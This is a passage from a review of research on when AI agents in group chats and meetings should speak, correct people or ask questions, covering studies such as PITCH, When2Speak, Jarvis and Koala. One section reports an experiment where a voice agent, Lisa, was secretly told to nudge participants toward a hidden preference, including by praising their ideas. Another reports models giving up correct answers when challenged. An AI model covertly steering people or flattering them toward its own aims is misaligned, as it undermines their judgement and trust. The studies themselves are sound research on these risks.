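Ten people watched recordings of games played entirely by AI agents, so this evidence is also indirect. They gave the thinking agents higher average ratings on all six questions, including 3.9 against 3.3 out of 7 for the timing of speech and silence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four viewers thought the random agents' games seemed more natural, three chose the thinking agents' games, and three called it a tie. The viewers' main complaint about the thinking agents was that they failed to answer direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to slowness, because their agent needs five language model calls before it can speak and the simpler one needs two.

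These games don't settle whether a system should write a remark before or after deciding to speak. The argument for writing first is still strong, because the system can't estimate a remark's value without knowing what the remark is. But writing and evaluating remarks takes time, and the system should skip most of that work when someone has asked it a question and is waiting.

### When people would have wanted the message

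None of these studies asked participants when they would have welcomed a particular piece of information. A transcript can't show this, because it records only what people said. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements and published them as a benchmark called PITCH.

PITCH contains 1,091 judgements about whether and when an AI should add a message to a group chat. Eighty-nine people, in groups of two to four, held 35 unscripted text chats of 15 to 25 minutes, in which they discussed a research topic or planned an imaginary trip or event. Afterwards, they reread the chat and wrote factual messages that an AI could usefully have added, 384 in all, such as where to find cheap seafood in Boston. For each message, members of the group marked the *ideal turn* to insert it after and the *acceptable window*, which runs from the first turn where the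 message would be relevant to the last where it would still be useful. They could also say that it shouldn't appear at all. They then saw one another's choices and could change their own, but they kept 85 percent of the ideal turns they revisited.

The researchers then gave the messages to 15 models in 28 configurations, after removing any wording that hinted at where a message belonged. Because the message was fixed, the models only had to choose when to post it. In the live test, a model saw the chat one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to post. Its first "yes" was final. In an easier version, it could also see the next five turns. In the easiest, it read the whole chat and picked a place for the message. People recruited online, who had not been in the chats, also took the live test. The table shows the percentage of messages placed well by each measure.

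| | On someone's ideal turn | In someone's window | In everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole chat visible | 57.8 | 92.7 | 73.3 |
| Models, live, next five turns visible | 22.4 | 52.2 | 27.8 |
| Models, live | 19.0 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Lay people, live | 23.7 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| Random turn | 3.7 | 25.5 | 7.6 |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the members' windows overlapped.

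Models are good at finding where a message belongs when they can see the whole chat, but they post too soon when the chat is live. They placed 46.4 percent of live messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0 percent after every window had closed. On average, participants wanted a message about halfway through the chat, but the models posted it about a quarter of the way through.

Some of this happens because the model can't take back a post. Suppose a message's window opens after 25 turns and a model has a 2.5 percent chance of posting too soon at each of them. It makes the right choice at 97.5 percent of those turns, but if the errors are independent, it still posts early in 1 − 0.975²⁵, or 47 percent, of cases. A real agent can't take back an interruption either. The same effect may also be why the lay people were early 39.7 percent of the time.

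The lay people scored 4.7 points higher than the average model on ideal turns, but that gap could be chance. Wang and colleagues give the size of the lay sample as 192 placements in one part of the paper and 331 in another, and the margin of error is around five or six points with either number. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning on, reached 32.8 percent, well above the lay people.

To see why models posted when they did, the researchers had another model classify the reasoning behind 4,349 decisions to post. In 92.8 percent of cases, the reasoning was only that the message was relevant to the current turn. In 7.0 percent, it was that the moment was right, and in 0.14 percent, about six cases, it included weighing whether to wait for a later moment. The count covers only decisions to post, so it leaves out any case where a model considered waiting and then waited. Still, the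 models seem to treat relevance as enough reason to post. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the models to decide whether to insert the message "now" and didn't mention that a later turn might suit it better. The researchers didn't test other wordings, but a designer could try one with little effort by having the model name the most likely better moment before it is allowed to post.

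PITCH provides less evidence about *whether* an AI should speak. Participants wrote the messages to be useful, and they wanted one left out in only 44 of the 1,091 judgements. People would surely reject an AI's own ideas more often. Participants also judged each message separately and in hindsight, and no message was posted in a live chat. A group that wanted the seafood tip at turn 30 might not want it if the AI had already spoken at turns 12 and 21.

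### Training on invented conversations

Thirty-five chats are enough to test a model but far too few to train one. For *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 conversations. They took questions and answers from Yahoo Answers, had a language model invent a group that might discuss each one, and had GPT-4 Turbo write the discussion. Each conversation has two to six people and an AI that speaks one to three times. Each turn became a training example labelled "speak" or "silent", for a total of 216,799. In 86 percent of the turns where the AI speaks, nobody has addressed it by name.

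They counted wrongful speech and wrongful silence separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the results were:

| | Spoke when it should have been silent | Silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| After training on labelled examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| After further training by reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outcomes, and here the researchers set the rewards to correct the excessive silence that the labelled examples had produced. About 14 of every 100 turns in the data call for speech. Over 100 turns, the reinforcement step adds between four and five contributions that the model would have missed, but it also adds about 16 interruptions. This is an improvement only if a missed contribution does more than three times as much harm as an interruption. In the library example, where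 the harm of an interruption is set at 6, the delivery date would have to be worth about 27 to justify the change, and it is worth 10.

Per-turn rates can also make interruptions seem less frequent than they would feel in a conversation. Over 25 turns when the AI should stay quiet, the model trained only on labelled examples would interrupt about once, and the version with reinforcement learning would interrupt five or six times.

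The experiment shows that training can change when a model speaks, and that a developer can choose which error to reduce. It also gives a practical reason to separate deciding whether to speak from writing the contribution. When Nama and colleagues trained models to do both at once, the models missed between 74 and 79 percent of the moments when they should have spoken.

It can't show that people would welcome the result. GPT-4 Turbo decided where the AI in each conversation should speak, under instructions to give every contribution a clear trigger, and the people in the scene then reacted in one of four scripted ways. A model that scores well has learned where GPT-4 Turbo would put an AI's remarks. Openings in real conversations are less obvious, and PITCH shows that the people present may not agree on where they are.

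### When members disagree about the moment

In PITCH, everyone in the group picked the same ideal turn for only 30 percent of the messages. For one message in ten, the earliest and latest choices were 19 or more turns apart. But for 77 percent of messages, at least one turn was acceptable to everyone. An AI should therefore aim for a turn that everyone finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's first choice. The window that suited everyone was typically only three turns long.

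For the remaining 23 percent, no turn suited everyone. Wang and colleagues found that people tended to agree on the timing when a message answered something specific, such as a question about a bus fare, and to disagree when it could be useful at two points. One group discussed food early on and again much later, so a suggestion about snacks fitted at either point. Averaging the two positions would have put the suggestion in between, where it didn't fit.

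When the windows don't overlap, the AI can compare the consequences of speaking too early and too late. A member who hears the delivery date too early has to remember it for ten minutes, but one who hears it after the group has settled on a plan may have to reopen the whole discussion, or may decide not to bother. If the group will make a decision between the two windows, the earlier one is usually safer. If the order doesn't matter, the AI can wait for the later one, and someone may bring up the point in the meantime.

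The AI can also ask whether people want the information. Horvitz treated asking the user as a third option alongside acting and doing nothing. An offer such as "I have the delivery date if you want it" does less good than the date itself when people want it, but less harm when they don't. Suppose the offer is worth 3 if they want the date and −2 if they don't, while announcing the date is worth 4 if they want it and −6 if they don't. The AI should then keep quiet if the chance that they want the date is below 40 percent, make the offer between 40 and 80 percent, and announce the date above 80 percent. In text chat, it can reply in a thread under the relevant message, so that people who have moved on can ignore it. Waiting before replying in a thread may not improve the placement much, though, since seeing five turns ahead raised the models' score on ideal turns only from 19.0 to 22.4 percent.

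### The cost of saying nothing

All of this evidence favors restraint, but it is easy to make an AI too restrained. People complain about interruptions, but when an AI withholds a useful fact, nobody in the conversation knows to complain. A developer who adjusts an agent in response to complaints will probably make it quieter and quieter, and won't see its worst failures in the feedback.

Suppose the supplier's emails also show that the new shelving will block one of the two fire exits from the children's room. Ruth is about to announce the opening date. The fact is worth 100 to the group before she does, and for simplicity nothing afterwards. An interruption still costs 6, so speaking now yields 94. If there is an even chance that someone else will raise it in time, waiting yields 50. The AI should wait only if it is more than 94 percent sure that another person will speak up, which it can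 hardly ever be. The rule that told it to hold back the delivery date tells it to speak at once about the exit. (When a person has just said something wrong, there is also the chance that they will correct themselves.)

An AI has to recognise such cases during the conversation. *ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stays silent unless the transcript contains evidence of one of eight kinds of trouble. Two of these apply to the fire exit example. A "forgotten constraint" is an earlier decision, budget or requirement that the group has overlooked, and a "risky commitment" is a decision the group is about to make without dealing with an important risk. The agent did better than the same models without this guidance, but the evidence is thin because another language model judged the results, the comparison models simply wrote the next message, and half of the test cases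 called for the AI to step in, far more than in an ordinary meeting. The list is more useful than the scores because it gives an AI something to look for other than relevance.

The cost-benefit rule would also have the AI warn people about unlikely dangers. If a needed warning is worth 100 and an interruption subtracts 6, the AI should speak even when there is only a 7 percent chance that the group needs the warning. But an AI that gives 13 false alarms for each real one will teach people to ignore it, which makes the real warning worth less than 100. No study described here measured this effect, since PITCH looked at one message at a time. Until one does, it seems sensible to reserve the low threshold for harm that the group couldn't undo, and to give the warning in one sentence so that the group loses only a few seconds if the AI is wrong.

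## When should it correct someone, and how long should it wait?

Suppose Joel tells the library meeting that the shelving will arrive on the 12th, but the AI has the supplier's email, which gives the 21st. Before anyone mentioned a date, the AI only had to judge whether the group wanted one. Now it has to consider that Joel may notice his mistake and correct it himself. People who catch a mistake in conversation usually give the speaker time to do that.

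### How people correct one another

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) worked out the pattern from recordings of ordinary talk. They studied *repair*, the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair doesn't require an error. For example, someone who stops to search for a name is repairing, even though they said nothing wrong. People also leave many errors unrepaired.

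One person may start and complete a repair, or one may start it and another complete it. Joel may break off and change "the 12th" to "the 21st" unprompted. Marek may say "The 12th?" and leave Joel to fix it. If Joel gets stuck on the date, Marek may supply it. Or Marek may say "No, the 21st", which both starts the repair and completes it.

The chances to start a repair come in a fixed order:

1. During the turn, the speaker can stop and change what they are saying.
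2. In the brief gap after the turn, the speaker can add a correction.
3. In the next turn, somebody else can point out the trouble.
4. In the turn after that, the speaker can still go back and fix it.

Nearly all repairs start in these three turns, and most start in the first, before anyone else has had a chance to start one. Listeners seldom interrupt to point out a mistake. They let the speaker finish, often wait a little longer, and then usually show where the problem is without correcting it. In one recording, Ken says that someone likes "that waiter over there". Al evidently knows the right word, but he only says "Wait-er?" and lets Ken correct himself. Ken answers "Waitress, sorry", and Al tells him that's better.

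Sometimes a listener can see that a statement is wrong and accepts it anyway. *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction* (Jefferson, 2007) describes cases where the speaker then corrected the mistake and the listener responded just as they had to the wrong version, perhaps to play down the mistake.

People rarely correct each other outright. Schegloff and colleagues found that people often soften a correction with "I think", turn it into a question ("You mean the 21st?") or make a joke of it. They argue that a listener who understands Joel well enough to correct him could also just continue the discussion. When the listener corrects him instead, people tend to hear disagreement.

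People mostly leave correcting to whoever made the mistake, and an AI's designer can rely on that finding. The evidence that people hesitate before correcting someone else is weaker. Kobin Kendrick, in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, timed 169 cases in which a listener responded to trouble in what someone had just said. The most common delay was about 700 milliseconds, against roughly 300 for answers to yes/no questions. But only 12 of the 169 were outright corrections, and those came quickly, with a median delay of 274 milliseconds. Twelve cases are very few, and they exclude softened corrections, because Kendrick counted a correction only if the person asserted it as definite. Kendrick also points out that listeners delay "What?" or "Who?" partly because they are still working out what they heard. It is therefore less clear that a prompt correction is rude.

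### What being corrected costs

Everyone in a meeting hears a correction. The person corrected has to stop what they were saying and respond, and the others may put less trust in that person's next claim. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that outright correction seemed more common from parents to children, and perhaps towards anyone still learning to do something. It may sting partly because it can imply that a competent adult is a beginner. *Jarvis*, a study of an AI that corrected people during live meetings, suggests that the harm is greater when the people involved differ more in status. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected "over and over".

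People might mind being corrected less when the correction comes from a machine, because they aren't competing with it for promotion. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people had written themselves with 50 that relied on Grok, the AI built into the social network X. Within a day, 36 of the self-written corrections had drawn a personal attack on the writer, and none of the Grok ones had. But users chose whether to bring in Grok, so the two sets of arguments may have differed in other ways. The study also can't show whether the people who were wrong minded any less, because it only measured what happened to the people correcting them. Its results may not apply to colleagues, who have to keep working together, as strangers on X do not.

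### How Jarvis decides

*Jarvis* presents an AI of the same name, which is the most direct attempt so far to build self-correction into an agent's timing. The AI joins a Zoom call as a participant and speaks aloud. Before the meeting, the group gives it a document, which it splits into numbered sentences. It can intervene unasked only on points that the document settles.

After each turn, a language model called the *monitor* gives the discussion one of six statuses. In the library meeting, with the supplier's email as the document, they would look like this:

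| Status | Example | Does Jarvis track it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | Joel says the 12th, and the email says the 21st | Yes |
| Missing fact | Ruth asks for the date and nobody knows it | Yes |
| Misattribution | Joel says the email promises free assembly, which it never mentions | Yes |
| On track | Joel gives the right date | No |
| Off topic | Marek asks who is taking the minutes | No |
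| Unanswerable | Ines asks who will unload the lorry, and the email doesn't say | No |

The monitor also gives the point under discussion a short label, such as "shelving delivery date", so the system can recognise it when people raise it again in different words.

In parallel, the same model checks whether the participants have already fixed any open problems. If a date was wrong, for example, someone has to state the right one. Repeating the wrong date or admitting to having forgotten the right one doesn't count. Ordinary code then confirms the model's judgement by looking for the correct value in the last three turns, and any numbers must match exactly.

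A *ledger* records the open problems and how many times the monitor has detected each. The *gate*, which is also ordinary code, lets Jarvis speak only if the monitor has detected the problem at least twice, the participants haven't fixed it, Jarvis hasn't already dealt with it, and the point isn't in a six-turn cooldown. The model then writes a correction of at most 25 words and must cite the sentences that support it. If it can't cite any, Jarvis uses the monitor's citation, and if there isn't one, Jarvis says nothing.

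When Joel says "the 12th", the count for the delivery date goes to one. If he adds "sorry, the 21st" on his next turn, Jarvis closes the problem in the ledger. If Ines says "So if it's here on the 12th, we can open on the 14th", the count goes to two and Jarvis prepares to speak. But if everyone nods and moves on to the letter to parents, the count stays at one and Jarvis never mentions the error. In its tests, 44 of the 166 false statements Jarvis missed were ones that the gate held back for another turn and never returned to. Repetition shows that a group is using a fact, but people can also accept a wrong date without repeating it. A better gate would also fire when the group is about to leave the subject.

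### How Jarvis enters the conversation

Once Jarvis has something to say, it waits for two seconds of silence before speaking. The 1.5 seconds of silence after Ines's proposal would have been too short. If a newer correction is ready before Jarvis can speak, it replaces the older one.

Jarvis stops talking when a person has spoken over it for half a second, which is long enough that an "mm hm" doesn't silence it. It stopped in 51 of 54 trials, going silent about half a second after the system registered the interruption. Afterwards, it starts again from the beginning if it had spoken for under two seconds, resumes at the interrupted sentence if it had spoken for two to five, and drops the rest if it had spoken for longer.

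Alternatively, Jarvis can raise its Zoom hand and wait for someone to say "go ahead, agent". If nobody does within a minute, it lowers the hand and discards the message. It can also turn a shared viewer to the page it is citing and mark the passage.

### What the tests found

The researchers first tested Jarvis's decisions on invented discussions between two simulated speakers about 180 research papers. They planted 24 events per paper, including questions and false statements, only some of which the speakers resolved.

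| Planted event | Right response | How often Jarvis did it |
|---|---|---|
| A question nobody answers | Answer it | 91% |
| A false statement nobody corrects | Correct it | 77% |
| A false statement the speaker corrects | Stay silent | 97% |
| A question another speaker answers | Stay silent | 97% |

When Jarvis responded to an unanswered question or an uncorrected error, it was at least partly right more than 95 percent of the time. Waiting made a large difference. With the gate's delay and the check for self-correction switched off, Jarvis spoke before the speaker could correct the error in 80 percent of cases.

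The 97 percent for corrected statements is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the period after the correction. The researchers counted earlier interruptions separately. The invented errors also fit the gate unusually well. When an error was going to stand, the speakers adopted it over the next two turns, which gave the monitor more chances to detect it. When the speaker was going to correct it, the correction came right after a short, neutral reply from the other person. In a real meeting, Ines might plan around the 12th for several turns before Joel looks at his email. The test conversations also had only two speakers, so there was no third person who might have caught the mistake.

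A live study followed, with 23 people in 14 Zoom sessions. In each session, a researcher and one or two participants discussed a paper they had read beforehand, and the researcher slipped in false statements from a set of cards. The participants also made 32 errors of their own, which are a better test than the planted ones. Jarvis acted on 19 of these, a person corrected four first, and nobody corrected the other nine. Of Jarvis's 164 planned interventions, 148 were fully right, 15 were partly right, and one was wrong but never played.

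Of 23 people asked how Jarvis should enter a conversation, ten chose hand-raising, five chose direct speech and eight said it depended. They also rated hand-raising as less intrusive. Jarvis usually waited 6.5 seconds for permission to speak, but in the slowest tenth of cases it waited more than 50 seconds, because people let the current speaker finish before calling on it. Twenty-one of the 23 preferred to see the source of an answer, and average trust in the answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of 5 when the source appeared. Everyone tried the features in the same order, so some of the rise may have come from getting used to the system.

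In ten cases, a person supplied the right fact after Jarvis had decided to speak but before it did, and nine of these happened outside its direct-speech mode. The researchers treat this as a drawback of the delay, since Jarvis then repeated what everyone had just heard. (In one case, it corrected a figure three seconds after the session leader had.) But waiting is supposed to let people make the correction themselves. Jarvis just needed to check once more, right before speaking, whether someone already had. Some participants even read its pending answer on the screen and said the fact themselves, much as Ken said "waitress" after Al's prompt.

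All of this concerns facts that one document can settle. Jarvis did worse when a speaker credited the paper with a finding from somewhere else. Such statements made up 117 of the 166 false ones it missed. The document can also be out of date. If the supplier rang Joel this morning and promised the 12th, Joel is right and the email is wrong. Jarvis announces what the document states and its page number. Asking "The email says the 21st. Has that changed?" would give Joel the same information and let him correct himself or explain why no correction is needed. Schegloff and colleagues' account favours that form, though the Jarvis study didn't test it.

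### How long to wait, and when not to

The live study compared a version of Jarvis that spoke after detecting a problem once with one that waited for three detections. Participants' ratings didn't clearly favor either version, so the best wait is still unknown. A reasonable starting point is for the AI to let Joel finish, stay silent in the pause after his turn, and let the next person speak too, since Marek may catch the mistake. If no one has corrected the error and the group is starting to rely on it, the AI should speak at the next opening. If nothing depends on the date, it can let the mistake go, as people often do.

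In a text chat, the wrong date stays visible to anyone who arrives later. The AI can give Joel more time to edit his message, then attach a short reply to it even if the conversation has moved on.

The AI should cut its wait short when somebody is about to act on the error. Jarvis has no rule for this, so it would apply the same count, two seconds of silence and wait for permission to a misremembered sample size as to a wrong dose of medicine. As with the blocked fire exit, the AI should consider how much harm would follow and whether there is still time to prevent it. The last chance to correct the error can pass when the group votes, the meeting ends or a member leaves.

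If Ruth is about to email the parents an opening date based on the 12th, the AI should speak at the next point where the current speaker might be finished, without waiting for silence or a second mention: "Ruth, please hold that email. The supplier says the 21st." Asking her to hold it does little harm if the AI turns out to be wrong. Interrupting someone mid-sentence needs a stronger reason, such as Joel telling the builders by phone to drill where the plans show a gas pipe. An AI that normally raises its hand needs the group's advance permission to skip that step in such cases.

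### When the AI has not understood

An AI in a meeting will mishear names, lose track of what "it" refers to and miss things said over a coffee machine. People have the same trouble. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied informal conversation in 12 languages and found that listeners signalled a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, they did this in three main ways: an open signal such as "Huh?", a question about one part such as "Who?", and a guess to confirm such as "She had a boy?" They tended to use the most specific one they could, which left the other person less to do. Open signals were much more likely when there was noise or the listener was busy.

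An AI should do the same. Joel can answer "The shelving for the children's room?" with a yes, whereas "Sorry, could you clarify?" makes him guess what went wrong and repeat everything. But any question also takes up everyone else's time, so the AI should ask only if it needs the answer for something it is about to say or do. If it is just following along, somebody else may ask, or the next few turns may make the meaning clear.

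Language models have not been good at noticing when they need to ask. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models from 2024 and 2025 a set of maths problems, about half of which had no answer as worded. Depending on the model, only 18 to 45 percent of responses to these unanswerable problems avoided a definite answer. They also cite earlier work in which models' clarifying questions were often generic and became more frequent as a conversation went on, whereas people usually give up after one or two.

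### When the AI is wrong

When the AI makes a mistake, it has the first chance to correct it and should do so. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which people thought agents that corrected themselves were more capable than agents that made no errors. Those agents were helping with tasks, so their role was closer to that of an AI in a meeting than to that of a companion chatbot.

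An AI can't count on the group to catch what it misses. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked one-to-one with a conversational agent. When they knew that a machine had produced the words, they were less likely to question what they didn't understand. People may challenge an AI more readily in a group. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) found that when an AI took part in a shared discussion, people were more willing to team up and challenge it, and one sceptic could get the others to examine what it said more closely. However, the same people hesitated to interrupt the AI, just as they would hesitate to interrupt a colleague.

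When someone challenges the AI, it can cling to a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Lachenmaier and colleagues followed each answer with a query such as "Are you sure?" On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept more than 99 percent of its right answers but also over 70 percent of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 fixed most of its wrong answers but gave up many of its right ones. After a bare "Are you sure?", it would have gone from 95 right answers in every 100 to about 57. Both models are old now, and an exchange with one user about arithmetic is very different from a meeting.

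When someone challenges the AI, it should check its evidence again. If Marek asks, "Are you sure it's the 21st?", it should reread the email and, if the date is there, show him the line. If Marek says the supplier has since rung to change the date to the 12th, that is new evidence, and the AI should accept it and say, "Then the email is out of date. It's the 12th." It should keep any apology short so that the meeting can move on.

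When people reply to the AI, they show how they understood what it said. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, studied the repairs that speakers make at that point. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) explains that the speaker can still clear up a misunderstanding then, before it becomes the basis for what people do next. If the AI has said that "the shelving" comes on the 21st, and Ruth answers that the whole room will be furnished by then, the AI should tell her at once that the tables are coming separately.

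After that, conversation has no regular place for going back to correct a mistake. Suppose the AI itself misread the email and told the group the date was the 12th. Ruth chose an opening date, Ines drafted the letter to parents, and ten minutes later Marek finds the line that says the 21st. He has to reopen something the others regard as settled and contradict an AI they have been relying on. The AI should reread the email straight away and, if he is right, tell everyone, even if he raised it only in a side conversation with Joel. It should own the mistake, so that Ruth doesn't look careless for believing the AI, and say what needs to be rechecked: "I gave you the wrong date. It's the 21st, so the opening date and the letter to parents both need another look."

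This advice is based on how repair works, not on an experiment on AI errors. An AI with a full transcript is well placed to follow it because it can search for every later decision that used the wrong date, which nobody at the table could do from memory. The group should then decide whether to change its plans, because the opening date may still work. If Joel left before Marek spoke up, he needs a message, and the minutes need a visible correction so that nobody uses the 12th again at the next meeting.

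## Who should control whether it may speak?

An AI can decide for itself when to answer, contribute or correct. A group can also make part of that decision, as Jarvis's users did when they made it raise its hand and wait. The library group can choose among four arrangements, and its choice determines whether the AI's warning about the blocked fire exit reaches the group in time.

| Arrangement | What happens to the warning | What the group gains | What it gives up |
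|---|---|---|---|
| The AI speaks only when someone names it | It stays unsaid unless somebody happens to ask | No unwanted interruptions | Anything nobody thinks to ask about |
| It asks for the floor | The AI raises a hand, and the group hears the warning once someone calls on it | People choose the moment | Speed, and the attention of whoever has to notice the hand |
| It speaks freely | The group hears it at the next opening | Speed, with no effort from anyone | Some control over the conversation |
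| People consult it privately | Marek learns of it if he asks, then decides whether to tell the others | A conversation among people only | Sight of what Marek asked and what the AI answered |

### Speaking when named or speaking freely

*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of an AI agent, Koala, that spoke only when named with one that could also speak unprompted. Eighteen IBM employees brainstormed in Slack in groups of three, for three minutes at a time, on topics such as giveaways for a customer conference. Each group worked first without Koala, then with the version that replied only when named, and then with the version that also posted whenever it scored its own draft highly enough.

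Thirteen of the 18 participants liked the version that spoke only when called by name best, and nobody preferred to work without Koala. People found the freer version distracting and long-winded. One likened it to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others to participate", and another couldn't build on colleagues' ideas because the chat moved so fast.

The transcripts help explain the complaints. Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024), in *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, traced what became of every idea in the sessions with Koala. The agent proposed 124 of the 171 ideas, and nobody took up most of them. The groups chose 36 ideas in the end, and a dozen of those had started with Koala. They chose about one in ten of Koala's ideas, compared with about half of the ideas that people proposed. To get Koala's dozen, people had to read more than a hundred of its other suggestions.

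The freer version always came last, so tiredness may have counted against it. Nine months later, 14 of the same people tried a new version, with a panel that let any member change four settings at any time:

- whether Koala spoke freely or only when named
- how valuable a remark had to be before Koala posted it (50, 75 or 90 on its own 100-point scale)
- whether its replies went into the main channel or into threads
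- whether the channel showed long messages in full or cut them short

Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, and no group switched Koala to the name-only setting that most of them had once preferred. The panel probably wasn't the only reason, because the new version also used a newer language model and a prompt with instructions not to dominate. Participants already described Koala as quieter and better timed before they had seen the panel.

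People wanted to adjust different things. Two wanted Koala to keep quiet until the humans had started, and one wanted it to match the group's pace. Another disliked its cheering ("that's a great idea!") and wanted a neutral tone. Some wanted to change the settings partway through, because a group needs more from an AI when it is short of ideas than when it is choosing between them. A setting fixed at the start of a meeting will therefore be wrong for part of it.

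Some controls also caused problems. One participant assumed that "high" would make Koala speak more, but it raised the threshold for speaking, so Koala spoke less. Three groups moved Koala's replies into threads to reduce distraction, but then lost time opening the threads. Threads may suit a slow group chat better than a three-minute brainstorm.

Other people told Koala what they wanted, as in "koala - leave the rest to us, ok?" This is the most natural way to control Koala, but everyone else has to read the request, and participants worried that Koala might misunderstand and talk more. One participant suggested that Koala should respond to a complaint by showing people how to change the settings, rather than changing them itself.

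### At the table, at the edge or in another room

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* describes an experiment on what an AI's place in a conversation does to the people in it. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners talked by video with a voice agent called Lisa. They played consultants to a school and had 12 to 15 minutes for each of three tasks: inventing signature pizzas, planning a course on global citizenship, and deciding which rooms a school on Mars should build first. The researchers gave one member of each pair a mild preference and the other a strong one. They also gave Lisa a preference, such as putting cultural spaces first on Mars, and instructed it to nudge the pair that way. The pairs didn't know this. Each pair used a different mode for each task:

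- **Roundtable:** Lisa appeared at the table, as prominent as the people. It could speak after three seconds of silence or raise its hand with an audible ping, and the pair had no button to stop it.
- **Peripheral:** Lisa appeared smaller, at the edge. It heard everything but could only raise its hand, without a ping. Either person could bring it to the table, where it behaved as in Roundtable, and could send it back at any time.
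- **Breakout:** Lisa was absent and heard none of the main discussion. Each person could visit it in a private room.

The researchers labelled each turn of talk, for example as a new idea or a disagreement, and mapped which kinds tended to occur together. Breakout differed from Roundtable by 0.82 standard deviations overall. When they counted only what people said to or about Lisa, the difference was 1.8, and Breakout differed from Peripheral by nearly as much.

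In Roundtable, people challenged Lisa together, but they also treated it as a colleague. They invited it to speak during lulls and asked it to confirm things they already agreed on, and each invitation gave it another chance to push its preference. Several knew that this courtesy was unnecessary. One admitted to arguing more gently than they would have in private, because their partner was watching. Lisa tended to side with whoever had the stronger opinion, and that person often softened their view so that their partner wouldn't feel outnumbered.

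Peripheral gave people a button for removing Lisa, but they hardly used it. Most invited Lisa in sooner than they had planned, often because they were curious about its raised hand. Lisa raised its hand automatically after two minutes without speaking, whether or not it had anything relevant to add. Once it had joined, most pairs let it stay for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. Removing it could mean having to explain why. One participant asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" and the partner gave in: "I don't want her in [but] you can invite her".

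Breakout let each person filter Lisa's replies. People agreed on what to ask, left when they disliked the answer, and took back only what seemed useful. But they arrived with a favourite idea and were less critical of a reply that praised it, so they didn't notice when Lisa used praise to steer them. When one participant asked about cooking as a way to bring students together, Lisa called it a great idea and suggested that the students also trace where each spice came from. This served Lisa's hidden aim of teaching them to see the world as one connected system. Another pair had agreed on cultural experiences such as a Japanese tea ceremony, but they came back from their rooms talking about trade routes, which set the tone for the rest of the discussion.

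Privacy also made people more competitive. In one pair, each person separately asked Lisa for help defeating the other's argument. People reported back selectively, and sometimes claimed Lisa's support for their side when they may not have had it.

The questionnaires support part of this account. Participants with strong preferences reported checking the validity of Lisa's statements more in Peripheral than in either other mode, and looking for errors more in Peripheral than in Breakout. Participants with mild preferences showed no significant difference. The best evidence that people examine a visible agent more critically therefore comes from only half the participants, and it favours Peripheral over Roundtable. The strong-preference participants also reported putting in more effort of their own in Roundtable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper reports. The paper gives a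 p-value of 0.046, but its test statistic corresponds to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 limit.

Participants rated Lisa's influence on their decisions about the same in all three modes. This could be because they didn't notice private persuasion, or because there was no more of it than in the open. The case for hidden persuasion therefore rests on the transcripts, where the researchers could recognise a nudge only because they had chosen Lisa's preference themselves. Someone reading an ordinary assistant's log would not have that knowledge.

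Most participants still ranked Peripheral first, and some said they liked being able to remove Lisa, though they seldom did. A designer could make that choice easier by having the AI return to the edge after each contribution, so that people would need to act only to keep it at the table. The researchers suggest a similar design, in which the agent automatically becomes less prominent as people stop engaging with it. For private use, they suggest showing the group some trace of what each person asked.

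*Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) proposes that members privately give a shared agent the points they want to make, and that the agent voice them to everyone present. The group can then question these points, although it may not know who raised them.

### ChatGPT's group chats

According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the company taught ChatGPT to follow a group conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Members could always get a reply by mentioning ChatGPT, and they could write instructions for how it behaved in each chat. Up to 20 people could share a conversation with it. OpenAI began a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on 13 November 2025 and started extending group chats worldwide a week later.

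Early testers had mixed experiences. Staff at Every, a media and software company, tried the feature together and described it in *ChatGPT Has Entered the Chat*. One contributor called the length of ChatGPT's messages "overwhelming in groups", and the chief executive, Dan Shipper, wanted a way to talk to the other people without interrupting ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* describes a mostly quiet ChatGPT in a chat about breakfast restaurants and a much more talkative one in a chat about which film to watch. The reviewer was happy with both. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) raised the general worry about bots that interrupt or help too much, which it called the "Clippy effect" after Microsoft's old paperclip assistant.

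These are a few first impressions, but they suggest that controlling when an AI speaks isn't enough. A group may also need to limit how much it says each time, as Koala's setting for long messages did.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI stopped letting people create or join group chats. Existing chats became read-only in the UK, while people elsewhere could keep sending messages for the time being. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says the company wanted a simpler product and would apply the lessons from group chats elsewhere. The notice doesn't mention how the model behaved in groups, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that people disliked an AI that decided for itself when to speak. OpenAI is also still interested in groups. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published that September, described ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate".

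### What workplace assistants do now

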